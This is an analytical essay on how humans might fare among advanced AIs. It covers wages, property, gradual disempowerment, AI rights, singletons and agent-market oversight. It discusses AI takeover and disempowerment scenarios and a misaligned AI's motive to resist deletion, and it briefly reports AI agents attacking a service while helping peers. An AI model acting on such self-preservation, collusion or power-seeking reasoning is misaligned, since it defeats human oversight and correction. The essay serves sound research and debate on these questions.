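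Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people might still find work even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who is quicker at tax returns than her accountant still hires him, because she earns more by spending that time in court. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 from an hour of computing by designing drugs. If a tax return would take the AI one hour and a person five, the AI gains by hiring the person at any wage below $200 an hour.

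This only works while computing power is scarce. If anyone could add more of it for $2 an hour, an extra hour would soon be worth about $2, and the AI would pay the person at most 40 cents. Salib and Goldstein also concede that the argument fails if AIs are short of something people need to live, such as energy. AIs would then do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Trade based on comparative advantage can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food and rent.

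### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Unlike horses, people own things. If they kept a large share of the world's capital, they could be very rich without working. Suppose they own 10 per cent of it, and the total grows by 30 per cent a year:

| Yearly growth of human holdings | Holdings after 20 years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times as large | 0.1% |
| 27% | 119 times as large | 6.3% |
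| 30% | 190 times as large | 10% |

People would be in the top row if they owned mostly houses and shares in slow-growing, old-fashioned firms. They would also be there if they earned the full 30 per cent return but spent nine-tenths of it, as people without wages might have to. If they spent only a tenth of the return, they would be in the middle row.

Even in the top row, humans end up 80 per cent richer, so AIs have outcompeted them only by shrinking their share. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares humans to aristocrats, who adapted to a changing world, and suggests that individuals could thrive while humanity's influence dwindled. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who draws the opposite lesson from the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Both are right about the aristocrats,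 but the comparison with AIs is imperfect because the entrepreneurs ate the same food as the aristocrats, used the same courts and sometimes married into their families.

Higher incomes may not help people if AIs bid up the price of necessities. Suppose a household spends a quarter of its income on food, heating and housing, and its income then rises by 80 per cent. If those necessities became more than about seven times as expensive, the household couldn't buy the same amounts even if it spent all its income on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. Necessities could become more expensive because AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, even if entertainment becomes almost free.

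### Would AIs respect human property?

Hanson has argued that people who expect to retire among AIs should care mostly about whether those AIs obey the law. AIs will need property law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers people, they could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer run.

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* uses Alaska as an analogy to explain why strong AIs might not rob weak humans. Leaving out federal property, Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it. Assadi argues that once seizing property becomes normal, everyone fears being next. Even those who keep their property find little to buy, because others stop working and investing. AIs that robbed humans would create the same fear among AIs.

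The smaller the human share of wealth, the less AIs gain by taking it. If people own 0.1 per cent of everything, and AIs seize that share and divide it in proportion to their own wealth, each AI becomes about 0.1 per cent richer. An AI should refuse to take part if it thinks the theft would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than 0.1 percentage points.

But the theft raises that chance only if AIs see it as a precedent. They could enforce strict property law among themselves and leave humans out of it. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Filan (2026), mentions the case of Tasmania. British settlers there bought, sold and inherited land under English law while taking the island from its Aboriginal inhabitants, and this doesn't seem to have made them worry much about their own land titles. AIs could draw an equally obvious line between software and biology.

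But AIs may differ from each other much more than the settlers did. An older model that expects newer ones to overtake it has reason to want a rule that protects whoever has fallen behind. People could also make themselves harder to single out by holding their wealth in the same funds and companies as AIs. Human property therefore seems safest in a world with many AIs of unequal strength that share investments with humans. It would be much less safe with only three or four AIs, which could privately agree to take it.

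AIs could also take what humans own gradually. A government that answered to AIs could legally tax land until its human owners had to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) warn that people might become too weak to defend their property rights just as competition from AI made necessities unaffordable.

### The production web

People could also lose control without anybody robbing them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story that starts with software for advising managers. Companies find that the software can do the managing itself, and those that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can make almost anything without outside help. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

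Goods become so cheap that nobody can convince a court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people are sure the firms aren't serving them, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch tells the story in three versions. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and countries loosen their rules to attract them. Competition to produce more leads all three to the same outcome. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting or shutting down a single AI would therefore achieve little, so he wants agreements that reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

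Other researchers objected that the story never explains why the firms stop serving their owners. They argued that an AI that did what its firm's shareholders wanted could compete as hard as any other and still pay them the proceeds. It would also warn the board if things were going wrong, and if oxygen ran short, it would try to secure some for the people it worked for.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, each board tells its AI to check in less often because rival firms' AIs have already stopped, though each board wishes everyone would slow down. If every unchecked decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, only 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 decisions. But this assumes that the errors compound and nobody corrects them, which is a strange assumption about a very capable system that is still trying to please its owners.

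The beginning of the story is easier to believe than the end. Firms would plausibly hand over decisions to AIs to keep up with competitors, and regulators would plausibly lose track. But the firms' owners would suffocate only if the AIs were badly misaligned or the owners had lost their claims on the firms. Most people own few shares, though, so a firm could serve its owners faithfully and do nothing for everyone else.

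### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument from firms to the whole of society. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because all three depend on them, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AIs did the work and made more of the purchasing decisions, companies would have less reason to make what people want.

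Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. If AIs could sustain an ideology among themselves, it could survive even if it ruined every human who believed it. AI could also produce and test persuasive messages much faster than societies learn to resist them.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. A government with oil money doesn't need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

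Even a healthy state might not protect people in an economy that no longer needed them. If it taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A country that restricted AI to avoid this could fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process, though they suggest measuring AI's influence, taxing its revenues and limiting what it can own.

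*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing a revolt or a collapse in spending. In a world of rival powers, however, an interruption in one country might just let another take the lead.

People might also notice what was happening and use AI to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions isn't enough, because each could do its job well while people as a whole lost influence. This argument is persuasive if the AIs work for companies and ministries, but less so if ordinary citizens also have capable AIs that could warn them early and bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates of this kind.

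### When rulers no longer need the ruled

Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, made the political part of this argument in September 2026. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and police to obey, officials to run the government and workers to pay taxes, and any of these groups can refuse. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for willing soldiers, AI could do the officials' jobs, and data centres could provide the revenue. A government might then keep holding elections without having to care much about its voters.

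Oil states offer some evidence for the prediction, but not all of them fit it. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. That is a reason to settle how people will share in AI's profits now, while their votes and labour still count. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its army, courts and tax offices, so it can't show what would happen if a government didn't need its people even for that work.

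Ball wants to prevent any single actor or small group from dominating the rest. He doesn't recommend spreading power as widely as possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. He also wants high-stakes actions by AIs to be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. This would help courts decide whom to punish, but it wouldn't restore the bargaining power that people had when a strike or a mutiny could stop a government.

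### Paying AIs to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to give people and AIs a reason to keep each other around. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. A misaligned AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and people then have a reason to attack it first. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack.

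Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. Promising not to delete it doesn't help much either, since people could break the promise later. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce many small trades like this, each of which would make both sides a little better off, though they couldn't enforce a treaty between humanity and its AIs, because a successful attack would leave no courts.

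If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein assume that the parties value later gains as much as earlier ones, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if trades are infrequent, even an unlimited number may not be enough. Suppose both sides value next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's. Trading every day forever is then worth about 21,000 to each side now, but trading once a week forever is worth only about 3,000, which is less than a successful attack. Larger trades, or trades that grew over time, could change this.

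Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other, because the game has become a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the other side cooperates too. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade is worth 21,000, a likelihood of about 6 per cent is enough. Giving AIs rights early could help by showing them that people intend to trade.

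Salib and Goldstein admit that the plan would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and that an AI might use its earnings to become that powerful. Rights would then have postponed the conflict and made it worse. They would therefore let an AI keep its rights only if it does not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They would also deny AIs comprehensive privacy rights and the right to improve or copy themselves freely. However, enforcing these restrictions becomes harder as the AIs grow richer.

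Their advice also conflicts with that of Kulveit and colleagues, who would consider restricting AI ownership of assets. A world in which AIs can own property might avoid a war and still leave people with 0.1 per cent of the wealth. That outcome may be worth accepting if AIs are strong enough to fight but would gain from trade, but there is little reason to accept it if people can still control them safely.

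The model also treats all AIs as one player, which is a weakness when applying it to a multipolar future. An AI among many could trade with other AIs, so it might be only slightly worse off without its human partners. But other AIs that valued trade with people could defend them. People would have to remain useful to enough strong AIs that those AIs would rather protect them than join an alliance against them.

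### Which of these losses would a singleton bring?

Wages would fall under a singleton too, because cheap AI copies can replace workers no matter who owns the copies. Ball's argument also applies to a single ruler. A world government with automated police and revenue from data centres would not need its subjects any more than fifty rival governments would, and its subjects could not move to another country.

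Property and contracts could be less secure under a singleton, an AI that no other agent could overpower. It could take people's property without fearing that a stronger agent would do the same to it, and no court could make it keep a bargain. The proposal to make peace through trade therefore depends on preventing any AI from becoming a singleton.

A singleton, however, could end the competition that drives the production web and pushes governments to replace their people. Independent powers would have to agree to end it, unless protecting people put them at too small a disadvantage to matter.

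Supporting humans might take very little of the world's wealth. If humans owned 0.1 per cent of it, an agent could double what they have by giving them another 0.1 per cent. Even an agent that cared about humans only slightly might do that, and with many independent agents there is a better chance that at least one would. But it could help only the people it could reach, and it would have to give up far more if they needed the same land and energy that the agents were competing for.

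## Would many powers remain many?

People can bargain with different powers, or move between them, only while several exist. A multipolar world could become a singleton in four ways: one power could conquer the others, one could outgrow the others, the powers could merge by choice, or they could join an alliance that no member could leave.

Hoffman assumes in *Paths to singleton* that a multipolar world can become a singleton but not the reverse, because a singleton would have the motive and the means to stop new rivals from arising. If so, even a small yearly chance of consolidation adds up. At 1 per cent a year, a multipolar world would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But if a singleton also had a 5 per cent chance of breaking up each year, the world would be multipolar about 83 per cent of the time in the long run. The long-run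 outcome therefore depends as much on how long singletons last as on how easily they form.

### Conquest and surrender

Conquest is often not worthwhile for humans because it is expensive and because a victim's most valuable asset is often their ability to work, which is worth much less if the conqueror enslaves them. An AI could avoid that loss by running copies of itself on chips captured from a rival. The rival might respond by designing its hardware to become useless if captured.

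Suppose five powers each have a fifth of the world's computing power, and the winner of a war takes the loser's share. Under the conflict formula from the economics of war, with *m* set to 2, each side has an even chance of winning the first war. The winner then has 40 per cent of the total, and if it fights the other three in turn, its chances of winning each war are 80, 90 and 94 per cent. If those three join forces right after the first war, its chance of beating them falls to 31 per cent. Whether the world stays multipolar may depend on how quickly the survivors unite.

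A weaker power might also surrender by merging its goals with the stronger one's. Hoffman suggests that if the weaker agent had 30 per cent of their combined resources, its goals might get up to 30 per cent. If the same formula applied and a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the weaker agent could expect 14 per cent from fighting and the stronger one 76 per cent. Both would prefer merging to fighting if the weaker agent's goals got between 14 and 24 per cent.

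Powers could even become one without negotiating. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, Bostrom would count them together as a singleton.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, leaving aside whether its rivals would attack it first. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. AGI might make growth accelerate, because output could buy more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. (Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Forethought acknowledges.)

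In Forethought's model, a country's output after *t* years is

*Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* sets the pace. Its growth rate is *k* times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose A starts with 60 units and grows at 6 per cent a year, while B starts with 40 and grows at 4 per cent:

| Years | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
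| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the formula gives A infinite output, so it must fail before then.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. If the United States has 25 per cent of world output, the rest of the world can trade as a bloc with 75 per cent and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total above half, as America's already do. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (Eight times 25 per cent is impossible, so the comparison is presumably with the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

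The leader would also have to do without some foreign goods, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's example, suddenly ending trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third, so the leader's share of world output stays the same. Separating gradually would be less disruptive.

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They can take apart a robot, hack a laboratory or train their own models on the leader's outputs. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems' help to, say, German factories, and the robots those factories built would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep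 its technology to itself. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending today's export controls on chips.

Current American policy doesn't look like such an effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) sets out the Trump administration's aim of global dominance through technology exports. Exports may win customers and influence, but in Forethought's model a leader also loses its lead by exporting its technology.

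Copying might become harder once AIs do the research. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would then decline, because no human would know the secrets. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Followers don't always catch up even when they can copy. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Rival powers with their own laboratories should do better than Mali, but they might still not keep up if the leader's economy doubles every few weeks.

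A group that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the rest. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could do the same, and so on until two people remained. If everyone foresaw this, the splitting might stop earlier. A group of three equal members is unstable, because two can abandon the third. A group of four may be stable, because any three who abandoned the fourth would be left in an unstable group. By the same reasoning, groups of eight, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. So 64 of the original 100 could safely abandon the other 36. Fear of being next can therefore stop the process without protecting the first people abandoned. Forethought adds that a shared ideology, binding commitments or a national government could also reassure members of a bloc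 that they wouldn't be next.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system, and its rivals could not reverse that by catching up technologically. It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of output could claim much more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

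Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, though it finds the idea surprisingly plausible. It imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If the machinery could copy itself every month, nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion in nine months. With a doubling time of one year, Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AGI, this would take nine years, and by then the monopoly would probably be gone. Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself very rapidly.

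### Copies that trust one another

A power may also pull ahead because its members cooperate unusually well. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulations, the uploaded minds in Hanson's essays, would face pressure to form *superorganisms*. These are groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive on short tasks. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

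Deletion also solves a problem of trust. Copies start with the same loyalties but may drift apart as their experiences differ. If each copy works briefly and is then replaced by a fresh copy of a tested original, it has little time to drift. The group can therefore coordinate without courts or contracts. It can also keep a valuable skill scarce, because its members won't secretly sell extra copies of themselves.

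In a fully competitive market, a few people willing to live this way could be enough to price out everyone else. Suppose a unit of computing power costs 1 and an ordinary emulation earns exactly 1 by using it. A superorganism that earns 1.2 can bid the price up to 1.1 and still profit, but ordinary emulations can then no longer afford to run. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, and people with that view might not mind deletion.

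A country could ban superorganisms, but it might then fall behind countries that didn't. Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals would see a 90 per cent chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the deaths like ordinary deletion and use the spoils of war to replace the lost copies.

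Superorganisms would make central control easier too. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one trusted mind, and perhaps assign a copy to watch each resident. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

Rivals could also form an alliance that nobody can leave. Each rival would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would search every member's territory. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and the teams would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. Any inspector could warn the world about a violation. Shulman thinks that expanding this system could eventually produce a singleton. On his account, superorganisms therefore increase the danger of a bad singleton but reduce the danger of endless competition.

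Language models fit part of this description. Developers already run and delete many copies, and some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face put their own chances at risk to help their peers. But in Payne's nuclear simulation, two copies of Claude with opposing roles crossed the nuclear threshold within four turns. A shared origin doesn't make copies loyal to each other if their instructions make them opponents.

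### From bands to a world state

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He argues partly from the growing scale of political organisation. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and countries have since added regional alliances and international organisations. If this trend continues, it ends in a single world order. He also expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, though cryptography might make central control harder. A catastrophe could speed up the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

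Bostrom himself points out, in his paper on evolution, that even a robust past trend may not continue. The same caution applies to political integration. That trend also looks less clear if we count states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. Cooperation between states has grown over the same period, but neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations could overrule a great power.

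The last step, to a single world state, may also differ from the earlier ones. Many smaller groups united partly to defend themselves against outsiders, and a world state would have no outsiders. A shared danger such as uncontrolled AI might push states to unite instead, though climate change hasn't led them to form a world government.

The hypothesis is easier to accept because it has no deadline and because Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers many arrangements. Distance is the main thing that could make it false in the long run, since settlers too far apart to affect each other could form many separate singletons. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could prevent this by delaying space settlement until it knew how to give every colonist, and their descendants, a lasting desire to obey its basic laws.

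### Are two powers safer than five?

Consolidation could also stop before only one power remained. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether two great powers or several are more likely to keep the peace. Waltz (1964) favoured two in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, while Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued for several the same year.

Deutsch and Singer argued that hostility is less likely to harden among several powers, because an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. They also argued that a spiralling arms race is less likely, because each power has to divide its attention among its rivals. One of five powers can give each rival only a quarter of its attention on average, instead of the full attention it could give a single rival.

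Waltz thought that divided attention led to miscalculation. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argues that two dominant powers always know who threatens them, so they tend to overreact. He considers this the smaller danger, because overreaction usually wastes money or leads to limited wars, whereas miscalculation can lead to a world war. Two dominant powers can also restrain their allies. In 1914 Germany felt it had to support Austria-Hungary because it needed the alliance. In 1956 the United States could oppose Britain and France over Suez because its security didn't depend on them.

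Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* suggests that each side was partly right. It separates how power is distributed from how countries form alliances. In data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, wars tended to be smaller when two countries held most of the power. War was more common in the twentieth century when countries formed two tight camps, though Wayman didn't find this for the nineteenth. The best arrangement might therefore be two dominant powers with loose alliances. But these are correlations from a small number of great powers, and Waltz's main example of a stable two-power world is the Cold War.

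Some of Waltz's assumptions would fail for superintelligent powers. He treats each state as a single actor that wants at least to survive. If a superorganism can accept losing 90 per cent of its members, threats that made the Cold War powers cautious might not deter it. He also expects the system to change when the number of great powers changes. That number has usually changed slowly, but agents that can copy, divide and merge might change it in days, before anyone learned how to keep the peace at the old number.

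Uneven growth is especially dangerous when there are only two powers. In Forethought's model, a power with 52 per cent of world output eventually leaves one with 48 per cent far behind, and the weaker side has nobody to help it. If one of five powers has 28 per cent and the others have 18 each, those four can trade as a bloc with 72 per cent and outgrow the leader. Several powers therefore seem more likely than two to survive a sudden surge by one of them. But the others have to notice the surge and unite in time, and Waltz's point about miscalculation is a reason to doubt that they would.

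### Shared rules

The powers might remain independent for longer if they agreed on a few common rules. The simplest way to enforce these rules would be a minimal authority. It would prevent attacks and the seizure of unclaimed resources, and leave everything else alone. Bostrom thinks such an authority could allow experiments, because it could still intervene if one went badly. But it would have to be stronger than any power it policed, and a mistake in its design might last as long as the authority itself.

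Several overlapping authorities, like the layers of organisation in Ostrom's study of commons, would be harder for one power to control than a single one. Suppose each of five inspectorates has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a rival's control, and any three can order a data centre to close. The chance that a rival controls at least three is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single inspectorate. This advantage would disappear if the same method of gaining control worked on all five.

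In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose combining central rules with several overseers. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. For example, one agent might search for company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. Developers who tested only individual agents might not notice if such a network became generally intelligent.

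They therefore want agents to trade inside a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a sandbox economy and uses the word "permeability" for how much it and the outside economy can influence each other. A completely sealed market would be safer but nearly useless, so people would have to monitor every connection to the outside. Tomašev and colleagues propose these rules, among others:

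- Every agent has a permanent identity that leads back to a legal owner.
- Circuit breakers slow or stop trading after a sudden surge in transactions or resource use.
- Agents that impose costs on others pay for them. One that adds mostly redundant data to a shared database, for instance, pays a higher fee.
- Agents put down a deposit before risky work and lose it if an independent overseer finds that they behaved maliciously or negligently.
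- No agent, owner or group may gather too much computing power.

Deposits may have to be large. If an agent can gain 10 by cheating and has a 5 per cent chance of losing both the gain and its deposit, the deposit has to be at least 190 to make cheating unprofitable.

Several independent bodies would have authority to investigate and intervene, while licensed private auditors and insurers would compete to certify agents. Overseers would keep some of their thresholds for intervening secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them.

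Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents might still lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers would pay extra for certified agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out another plan for governing agent economies, lists this competitive pressure as a gap because the plan's rules against monopoly don't deal with it. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their measures need further development, and that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them.

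These rules are most useful while agents operate in an economy that governments control. A superintelligent state or company could refuse to join the market, or try to control the people and machines that enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger. Even a decentralised market needs some central enforcement, and whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

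### How much would be decided at the top?

A world order that could reliably stop arms races and protect unclaimed resources in space might already be a singleton. It would have to prevent anyone from becoming strong enough to defy it in order to stop arms races, and decide who may settle where in order to protect the resources. Bostrom defines a singleton by these two abilities. The order could have both and still leave laws, religion and most taxes to its members.

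Someone who wants these protections but rejects every singleton may therefore be asking for something impossible. Arrangements that meet Bostrom's definition can still differ enormously:

| Arrangement | Decided at the top | Who can change it | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that members can leave | what members accept for now | any member, by leaving | no |
| Market rules under rival governments | how agents trade | the governments | no |
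| Alliance that nobody can leave | basic laws | members together | yes |
| Enforcer with a few fixed rules | attacks, weapons and unclaimed resources | perhaps nobody | yes, if no power can defy it |
| World dictatorship | anything | the dictator | yes |

An enforcer that nobody can change might be more dangerous than a broader government that its members can reform. Suppose ten powers discover a flaw in their shared rules, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of supporting the correction. If all ten have to agree, one refusal blocks it. If seven votes are enough, the correction has about a 99 per cent chance of passing, but seven powers could also vote to take what belongs to the other three. The powers might reasonably require unanimity for changes that threaten a member's existence and seven votes for everything else.
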